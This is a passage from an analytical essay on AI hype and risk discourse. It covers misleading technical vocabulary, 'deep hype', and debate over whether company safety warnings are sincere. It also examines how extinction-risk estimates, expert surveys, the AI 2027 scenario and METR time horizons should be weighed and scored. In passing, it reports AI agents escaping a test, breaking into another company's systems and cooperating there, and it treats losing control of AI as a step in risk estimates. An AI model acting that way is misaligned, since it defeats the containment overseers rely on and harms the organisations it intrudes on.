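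Polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, is usually harmless. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call it strategic when a speaker conveys different meanings to different audiences, or conveys a meaning they can later deny. For example, George W. Bush used to cite the 1857 *Dred Scott* ruling, which denied citizenship to Black Americans, as a bad Supreme Court decision. Opponents of abortion could take this as a hint that he would be willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned, though he had said nothing about it.

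The researchers call this practice "glosslighting" when it occurs in AI. A speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience understands it in the familiar sense, and the speaker falls back on the technical sense if anyone objects.

| Word | What many listeners hear | Technical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A mind perceiving things that aren't there | False or made-up output |
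| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Writing intermediate text before the answer |
| Introspection | Looking into one's own mind | Reporting facts about itself that a stronger model can't recover from the same training data |
| Alignment | Sharing human values | Doing well on measures such as learned human preferences |

The title of the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, says that the method "Elicits Reasoning", but the paper left open whether the model was actually reasoning. The word "alignment" can do more damage. If a company calls a model well aligned, a legislator may think that the model shares human values, when the company has only measured how often people prefer the model's answers.

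LaCroix and colleagues require only that the misunderstanding be foreseeable and that institutions reward it, not that anyone intend to deceive. Outsiders can apply this test without knowing what the speaker intended, but it makes the charge easy to bring. Physicists talk about "force" and engineers about computer "memory", and hardly anyone is misled. The charge should therefore also require that a real audience is likely to misunderstand and that the speaker benefits, as is the case with Altman's use of "singularity".

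Some of the critics' own phrases do this too. Phillips recalls that Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their book *The AI Con*, treat AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete, and that Bender helped to popularise the name "stochastic parrot". The name is fair in the narrow sense that a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, but many people take it to mean that the model can only repeat what it has read. A critic who benefits from that impression, then retreats to the narrow sense when a model does something new, is also glosslighting.

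### Promises that nobody can check yet

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilization at some unspecified time. A company that makes such a promise can't fail visibly, as one that promises a better insulin can, and it can change the promise along the way. Deep hype can attract money and attention for decades, while ordinary hype soon runs out.

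Uncertainty sustains talk of superintelligence. People don't agree on what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive or what it will be worth. Its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, ethics and human survival are just as unclear. People fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", such as scenarios, prototypes and metaphors, which seem close to fact because scientists and engineers present them. These fictions are particularly useful to venture capitalists, who need a story about a distant future because they fund companies that may lose money for years in the hope of a few enormous successes. If the story includes saving humanity, they can also present a risky investment as a duty.

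These stories affect politics as well. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024. Participants never settled on a definition of AI, but they heard from Altman that it would contribute to "curing cancer", from Senator Richard Blumenthal that it would "help stop climate change", and from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about advanced AI for years, that it would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. According to the study, the industry's visions served as a substitute for evidence. Yet only Altman's remark came from the industry, so rules aimed only at companies would have missed the other two.

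The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that a supposedly unstoppable race to AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore what AI is doing to people now. Merchant (2026) reports in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that President Trump, in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and declared that the United States would officially call AI "Super Intelligence". The new name gave the public no information about what AI could do.

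But Belsunces Gonçalves's definition is weak because honest long-range forecasts can't be checked in the present either. They differ from deep hype if the speaker also makes predictions that could soon fail. Someone who expects AI to transform civilization by 2040 should be able to name something important that it will do next year and can't do now.

### Judging hype by the power it concentrates

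*Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026) argues that hype entrenches AI by concentrating power and money in the industry, spreading AI rapidly from one sector to the next, and leaving the public little say. Critics usually object that hype is inaccurate and propose teaching people how AI works. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, of the University of Michigan, think this is the wrong complaint, and they deliberately set accuracy aside to examine the effects of hype. They therefore recommend "contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of people who spread hype and organising to demand a different course.

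Blix and Glimmer had already argued in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that calling AI hype, a con or a bubble "falls woefully short". One of their examples is governments revoking visas because AI tools flagged something a person had said, which would be no less alarming if the tools worked perfectly.

Suppose a company truthfully tells a city council that its software processes benefit claims as accurately as the city's staff do. The council signs a ten-year contract that bars inspection of the software and early cancellation. Residents needed somebody to fight the contract. Nobody had said anything false, and the councillors understood the product well enough that a course in machine learning wouldn't have helped them.

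A rule against exaggeration would therefore not address everything Green and colleagues object to. OpenAI's announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof was true, and it probably helped the company attract money and staff. Accuracy still matters, however. If public claims were judged only by their effect on concentrated power, a useful lie against the industry would be as good as a useful truth. Chowdhary and colleagues don't recommend lying, but their standard gives no reason against it. Lying would also be a poor tactic. Residents who claim that the benefits software is useless will lose the argument as soon as the council publishes the test results.

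Finding out who gains power from a statement also requires accurate information. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how governments regulate them. In *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), a libertarian article in Reason, Matthew Petti blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. But in the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on developing superintelligent AI. Fear of extinction concentrates power if it leads to licences that only three companies can obtain, but does the opposite if it leads to a ban on what those companies most want to build. Someone who applies Green's standard would therefore have to judge each warning by the policy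 it is likely to produce.

The argument about power is most useful as a source of extra norms. Speakers should disclose what they stand to gain if the audience believes them. Journalists should ask who would make the decisions and who would bear the burden. Nobody should call a technology inevitable while a government could still stop it, because the claim is inaccurate and discourages people from trying to stop it.

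### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

In October the blogger Scott Alexander replied to people who see the warnings as a business strategy in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He separates three versions of their theory. In the advertising version, the warnings help sell AI by implying that a system capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. In the distraction version, they draw press coverage away from plagiarism and water use. In the most popular version, regulatory capture, they make AI seem so dangerous that the government may let only a few well-connected companies build it. Alexander considers all three clearly false and gives three reasons.

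The first is that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%.

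This is strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the fear. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", since Alexander offers no comparable survey of company staff. He also counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned, and people often keep the ideas they learned at a company after it stops paying them. Phillips adds people further from the AI companies, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, but Bailey's warning was about banks' computer systems, a very different risk from extinction.

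Alexander's second reason is that company leaders said the same things before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who didn't then work in technology, debated strategy for preventing an AI catastrophe with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped developers could cooperate. Amodei also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

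A belief held in 2013 can't have been invented to market a company founded in 2021, but an old belief can still become useful to a business. Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the original justification for OpenAI, which its founders set up to compete with DeepMind. Leaders can also change what they emphasise. Altman's September 2024 essay about the future of AI didn't mention extinction, but two years later he was calling for a slowdown.

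Alexander's third reason is that such plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". This is a good argument against the advertising theory, because the heads of the largest technology companies have usually played the danger down. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called it overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. If talk of extinction reliably sold AI, these executives would have had good reason to use it. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) also reports that AI shares fell while Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were calling for a slowdown, though shares fall for many reasons.

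It works less well against Lennard's version of the distraction theory. Lennard doesn't much care what the executives believe, and calls their warnings "highly convenient" at a time when opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The timing is weak evidence, because Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-ins can also explain it. Experiments can test whether extinction talk draws attention away from present harms. At least some of the attention it drew led to pressure on the companies. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) complains of yet another cycle of hype, but is glad that more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation.

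Regulatory capture is the hardest of the three to dismiss. A company can oppose one safety law and welcome another that suits it better, so capture remains possible even though OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls the proposals in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and finds no real sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. Capture doesn't require a plot. Executives who are sincerely frightened of AI and help to write the rules may still prefer ones their company can accept, so Alexander's evidence about sincerity doesn't rule this out.

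### Sincerity, profit and truth

Much of this argument goes wrong because people treat three questions as one: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker profits from it, and whether it is true. A warning can be sincere and profitable whether or not it is true. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but still regards their warnings as criti-hype. Alexander shows that Amodei's fear is old, which answers the first question but does little to settle the other two.

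People who offer reassurance about AI can also have a financial stake in it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried about extinction and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. His stake is a good reason to check his arguments, just as Amodei's is.

A calculation shows how much a company's profit motive should affect the weight given to its warnings. Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI is gravely dangerous at 10%, and then hears a company warn about it. If AI is dangerous, the company has an 80% chance of giving this warning. If it isn't, the company might still give it, with probability *q*, because warnings help sales. When *q* is 20%, the warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's estimate should rise to about 31%. When *q* is 80%, the warning is equally likely either way, so the estimate should stay at 10%.

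So even if the critics are completely right about companies' motives, they have shown at most that the companies' warnings are worthless as evidence. That leaves the listener's estimate at 10%, and they have to judge the danger in some other way. The warnings should lower that estimate only if companies are more likely to give them when there is no danger than when there is, and the critics haven't shown that. Phillips makes a similar point with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which a real wolf eventually comes.

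### Which premises AI has overtaken

Whether the warnings are true depends partly on what AI can do, and several of the critics' premises about that are out of date.

On 22 September, Gebru and Bender argued that the summer's mathematical results had turned out to be less novel under specialist scrutiny than they first looked. There is a real dispute over where OpenAI got its Navier–Stokes method, but nobody had proved the theorem before. The autumn's other proofs make the general claim untenable. One of them, in November, was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses that proof to mark how far AI has come since the chatbots of 2024.

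Their claim that the hacking incidents were really security failures is partly right. Poor security explains how the agents could get out of the test, but a weaker program in the same test would have stayed inside. Nor does poor security explain how the agents found a way into another company's systems or worked together once they were there.

Bender (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* in January that the technologies people call AI are "all separate systems" built for particular purposes, and that their shared name creates an illusion of flexibility. This is still true of programs that predict protein structures, match faces or recommend films, but it no longer describes the leading models well. On the Remote Labor Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, a single model attempts freelance work in fields as different as architecture, data analysis and video. Similarly, "autocomplete"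 may still describe how a model produces text, but it is now a poor guide to what the text can achieve.

Seymour starts from the philosophical premise that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. He argues that people call its regular behaviour a goal because that helps them predict it, and then mistakenly treat the goal as a real cause that can produce new goals, such as staying switched on. This mistake is worth watching for, but the argument for danger doesn't depend on it. A chess program doesn't want anything, yet it will defend its queen because moves that lose the queen tend to lose the game. Software that reliably finds steps towards a result may likewise find harmful ones, whether or not it has an inner life. Seymour also says that a model has no active persistence over time. That is true of its fixed weights but misleading about agents, which can keep notes and work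 on a task for days.

The critics are still right that superintelligence doesn't exist. Even Claude Fable 5.2 failed to match professionals on most of those freelance projects. But in November, Luccioni and LaCroix grouped AGI and superintelligence with "speculative or fictional constructs" that may never come about. It is fair to say they may never come about, but after the year's results, calling them fictional needs an argument.

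### What holds however capable AI becomes

Other parts of the critics' case don't depend on how capable AI is. A council that signs away its right to inspect software has made a bad deal however good the software is. Some criticisms even become more important as AI improves. If OpenAI's agents really can break into other companies, that is a reason to ask more of OpenAI, so critics can hold the company responsible without denying what its agents can do. Words with two meanings also mislead more as the stakes rise.

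Laws on "AI" can work even though the word covers no single kind of technology, contrary to Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that they must fail. Medicines work in thousands of unrelated ways, and governments regulate them by defining what counts as a medicine and setting different rules for different risks. But the example of medicines does support the more modest point that a law or a warning should specify which systems it covers.

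The case against the companies also doesn't depend on their warnings being insincere. Alexander opposes calls for worried staff to resign and alert the world. He wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead, build very powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin replies that this plan is much the same as the openly domineering one of people who simply want their own side to win. If a company's leaders think their work might kill everyone and carry on at full speed, their sincerity makes their conduct harder to defend.

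## How far predictions and probability estimates can be trusted

People on every side of the September argument repeated Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, but few asked how he reached it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Hubinger was sincere but thinks the number "seems plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work".

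Some probabilities do work roughly like that. A casino can find the odds of a roulette wheel from its design or by counting thousands of spins, but nobody can count how many civilisations have survived building superintelligence. Hubinger's number is a personal probability, which measures how strongly someone believes something. One way to find it is to compare the event with a random draw. If Hubinger means what he says, he thinks extinction by 2036 is more likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. This comparison works better than a bet because nobody could collect winnings after an extinction.

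Personal probabilities have to follow some rules. For example, nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely by 2030 than by 2036. But estimates of 0.1% and 90% can both satisfy these rules, so Ball is right to want reasons as well as a number.

### Estimates of different things

Listeners also need to know what a number refers to. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate alongside those of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks, assuming business as usual.

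| Whose estimate | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Not stated |
| Williams | 70% | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years |
| 272 experts | More than 10% for each of 18 risks | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 |

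The experts' "catastrophic" outcomes include losses that a single bad hurricane can cause, so their 10% is barely comparable to Hubinger's. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown. If Williams put the chance of that at 60%, and the risk otherwise at 10%, the overall estimate would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10%, or 46%. A headline that gave only the 70% would misstate Williams's view.

Sources can report different estimates even for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, while Alexander quotes him as saying between 10% and 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that people define "doom" differently, but different definitions are unlikely to explain the wide range in its list, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

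### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01, if the event doesn't happen, and (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, if it does.

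A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely things sometimes happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance and ten of them happen, the average score is 0.09. Someone who said 50% every time would average 0.25. Someone who knew which ten events would happen would score 0, so the score rewards more than good calibration.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a researcher believes the probability is *p* but announces *f*. The researcher should expect a score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The announcement affects only the second term, which is zero only when *f* equals *p*. A researcher who believes 10% should expect a score 0.04 worse for announcing 30% to get attention, and 0.01 worse for announcing 0% to seem sensible, than for announcing 10%.

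Scoring forecasts against outcomes can't show which forecasts of extinction were good. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. If it doesn't, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score (the squared error, where lower is better) of 0.000001, one of 10% gets 0.01 and one of 50% gets 0.25. The lowest forecast therefore gets the best score, however great the danger really was.

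Surviving a risky period also teaches people very little about how large the risk was, as with *Challenger*'s nine safe flights. A listener might be evenly divided between a forecaster who puts the risk over ten years at 1% and one who puts it at 10%. The first gives the decade a 99% chance of passing safely, and the second gives it 90%. If it does pass safely, the listener should favour the first forecaster by only 52% to 48%.

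People can score some of the steps behind an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. A researcher might reach 10% by giving a 50% chance that AI will outperform the best experts in every field by 2032, a 40% chance that developers would then permanently lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this would kill everyone. Anyone can score the first step in 2032. For the second, they can watch for smaller events, such as an agent that escapes from a test and stays free for a month. The third remains a judgement. If AI passed the first milestone in 2029, the researcher's estimate should double to 20%, and a researcher who still said 10% should explain why.

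### Who has been too early and who too late

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third, whether made in 1970 or 2005, placed it 15 to 25 years in the future. This is suspicious because forecasters have a reason to prefer dates that are soon enough to interest people but too distant to embarrass the forecaster if they turn out to be wrong.

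Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, found in 2016 that this comparison was based on a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. A critic quoted in Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* appears to make Armstrong and Sotala's original point about expert polls, citing research from 2012. The pattern of receding dates is a better reason to doubt experts' predictions.

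Famous people's predictions have done badly too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of eleven bold claims by early September. Only one of the five, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses included Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, and because these mostly concern how soon AI will do something impressive, the list will tend to over-represent people who expected too much.

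In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-term questions, estimated the risks of various dangers to humanity. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four measures of AI progress, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had put a 2.3% chance on AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84,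 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

All four measures depend on how quickly language models improve, so one wrong belief about that could have produced all four misses. The same people were too hopeful about green technology, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, depending on the group, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

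Across all the settled questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks. So even if superforecasters underestimated AI progress, it doesn't follow that they underestimated the danger. The lack of correlation could mean that short-term accuracy doesn't indicate good long-term judgement, or that 38 questions, many of them about carbon capture or nuclear weapons, are too few to reveal a connection. The next large batch of questions will be settled in 2030. Until then, a person's accuracy on other forecasts is little reason to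 give their estimate of extinction risk extra weight.

### Forecasts since 2025

Benjamin Todd scored a newer set of forecasts in October 2026 and found that most forecasters had again underestimated the pace of AI progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd has some interest in this conclusion, having argued in March 2025 that AI could match people at most tasks by 2030. But Todd also underestimated progress, predicting that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, when it had reached 94% by September.

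Todd explains that one cause of the error is that scores on such tests often rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off near the top. On this curve, a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as much underlying progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who added the same number of points each year were therefore bound to underestimate the rapid rise.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the median expert on a panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. For 2027, the panel's median was 10% and Todd's estimate was 7%. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, giving the panel's 10% forecast a Brier score of 0.81.

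Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a listener would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic output were right. The fact that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities is therefore weak evidence that its effects on society will come sooner than forecast.

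### The survey of AI researchers

Advocates and journalists who want to know what "AI researchers think" usually turn to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace has led since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) reports the results of the latest round, conducted in 2024. AI Impacts describes that round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

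The main question is how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has no time limit and doesn't define severe disempowerment. Alexander cites a 2024 result in which over half of respondents answered 10% or more, so that year's median was at least 10%. In 2023 the median was 5% on two versions of the question and 10% on a third, so showing that researchers have become more worried requires comparing answers to the same version.

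Averages need similar care. On the main version of the question in 2023, the median was 5%, but the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Both figures are correct, and a campaigner and a sceptic could each quote whichever suited them. The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question, which was put to the audience of a public event at Harvard. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried about it than most.

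Wording has an even greater effect on dates. In the 2023 survey, some researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave even odds by 2047. That date is within the range of 2040 to 2050 from an earlier poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Other researchers in the 2023 survey were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were responding to the picture each question brought to mind.

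Survey forecasts of AI timelines also depend on how analysts process the answers. Respondents give a few dates and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps take judgement.

Most researchers invited to take AI Impacts' surveys don't reply. In 2023, about 15% of roughly 20,000 did, and if worried people were more likely to answer, the results would exaggerate the worry. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think this effect is small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among respondents who had thought about the subject little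 or very little, the median risk estimate was still 5%.

That last result helps to rule out a biased sample, but it also shows that many respondents gave their answers little thought. Someone who has discussed extinction by AI once or twice may say 5% just because it sounds small but not negligible. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking AI models the same question. The models and some of the human respondents may largely be repeating what people have written.

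Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey's way of asking about extinction promotes fear of it. The survey tries to limit this effect by asking half the respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction, but no wording is neutral on a subject most people rarely think about.

Grace also calls the numbers rough estimates. The survey is strong evidence that more than a few eccentrics in AI take extinction seriously, but weak evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 2% or 30%. The 2024 respondents also thought AI wouldn't solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones until about 2054, but it had already done so by the year their answers were published. This is a reason to distrust their dates, though it has less bearing on their extinction estimates, which had no dates.

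### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to describe month by month how superintelligence might arrive. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. The agents become better than any human programmer by March 2027, then take over the research itself and produce superintelligence by about the end of the year. In one ending everyone dies, and in the other the developers slow down in time. Crucially, the story assumes that each generation of agents makes the next one arrive much sooner.

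*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous critic titotal, examines the code behind AI 2027's forecast dates. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the length of tasks AI could complete would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, after which the model has AI completing tasks of infinite length.

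On this assumption, the starting point has little effect on the forecast. If AI can do one-hour tasks today, it will manage tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in roughly 27 months. If it can only do one-second tasks today, it will take about 36 months. Cutting the starting task length by a factor of 3,600 delays the result by only nine months, so the forecast mostly reflects the assumption that progress will speed up, and the evidence for that was thin. Progress may still speed up, but readers who thought the dates were calculated from data were misled.

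The title of AI 2027 misled people too. The scenario described the year its authors thought most likely for superintelligence, which can differ from the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 5% to 2030 and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030. Kokotajlo's own 50% date was 2028 when the scenario came out, and some other contributors' dates were later.

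In December 2025 the group published a new model, which put the full automation of programming several years later than the old one had. Some people took this as an admission of failure. But progress in 2026 was fast. Todd reports that the group found events had moved 70–90% as quickly as in the scenario. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

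If that pace continued, the programming agents that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028. But the part of the scenario whose dates have passed is easier to predict than the rest. Revenue and test scores could match the scenario closely until AI takes over research, and then diverge from it. The later chapters also depend on many things going a particular way. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%, though a vivid story can make the whole sequence feel likelier than any one step.

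*AI 2027* would have caused its authors a good deal less trouble under a different title, but as an example of scenario writing it still compares well with most discussion of superintelligence. Its claims were specific enough to be proved wrong, its code allowed an outsider to find mistakes, and its authors later compared it with events.

### What 27 hours means

*AI 2027* relied heavily on METR's time horizons, as do most arguments about how soon AI will automate research. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It was about an hour for the best model in March 2025. The 27-hour figure for November 2026 comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

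A model may need far less than 27 hours itself, and the figure doesn't mean that a company could leave it unsupervised for three working days and rely on the result. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them reliably.

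The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A manager's work, for example, involves vague goals, colleagues who change their minds and mistakes discovered a year later. The 27-hour figure doesn't measure how much this difference matters. METR found in November that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the difference may not protect anyone's job for long.

The trend is still some of the best evidence about the pace of AI, and it allows forecasts that people can check. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. At the 3.6 months per doubling that METR reported in November, models would reach it around September 2027, and at the older rate of seven months, around June 2028. If they haven't reached it by the end of 2028, progress will have slowed. Measuring this will be difficult, however, because METR would have to pay skilled people to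 spend a month on each task.

### Changing one's mind in public

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

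This change of mind is more useful than most because Patel stated the old view, the new one and the evidence that came between them. Readers can judge whether the evidence justifies the change. Suppose someone had put the chance of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 at 20%. If they thought the year's mathematical proofs were 90% likely if such AI was coming by then and 30% likely if it wasn't, their estimate should rise to about 43%. To reach 90%, they would have to think the proofs were 36 times as likely if it was coming as if it wasn't.

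Because computers can check proofs, a model can practise on millions of problems and learn which attempts worked. AI research is fairly similar, since a researcher can measure whether a new training method gives a better model. However, each experiment may take weeks and a lot of computing power. The proofs therefore support Patel's forecast about AI researchers better than the one about every field.

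Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The two views are closer than they sound. Erdil gives a very fast outcome about a 20% chance, so he doesn't dismiss it. The forecasts also concern different events. Patel expects AI to match the best experts by 2030, by any route, while Erdil's 20% is for AI that surpasses them before 2029 through an intelligence explosion. Full automation is a third event, and it may require robots and many new factories. All three could turn out as both expect, with AI matching experts in 2030 and people still doing some of the work in 2039.

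Erdil's forecast is easier to score. At the start of 2029, its score will be 0.04 if there has been no such explosion and 0.64 if there has. Patel's can't be scored until Patel attaches a probability to "expects". AI falling short of the best experts in 2030 would be a mild surprise if the word means 60%, but it would make the forecast a serious error if the word means 95%.

### Forecasts that people can use

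The headline of Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, has experts saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Nothing that happens in 2027 could prove this false. A speaker who wanted to be held to it could say something like this:

"I put a 30% chance on AI agents matching professionals on at least 90% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects by 31 December 2027. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, but the remaining projects may be the hardest. If the best score is still below 60% next July, I'll lower my estimate. I'll publish the result in January 2028 either way."

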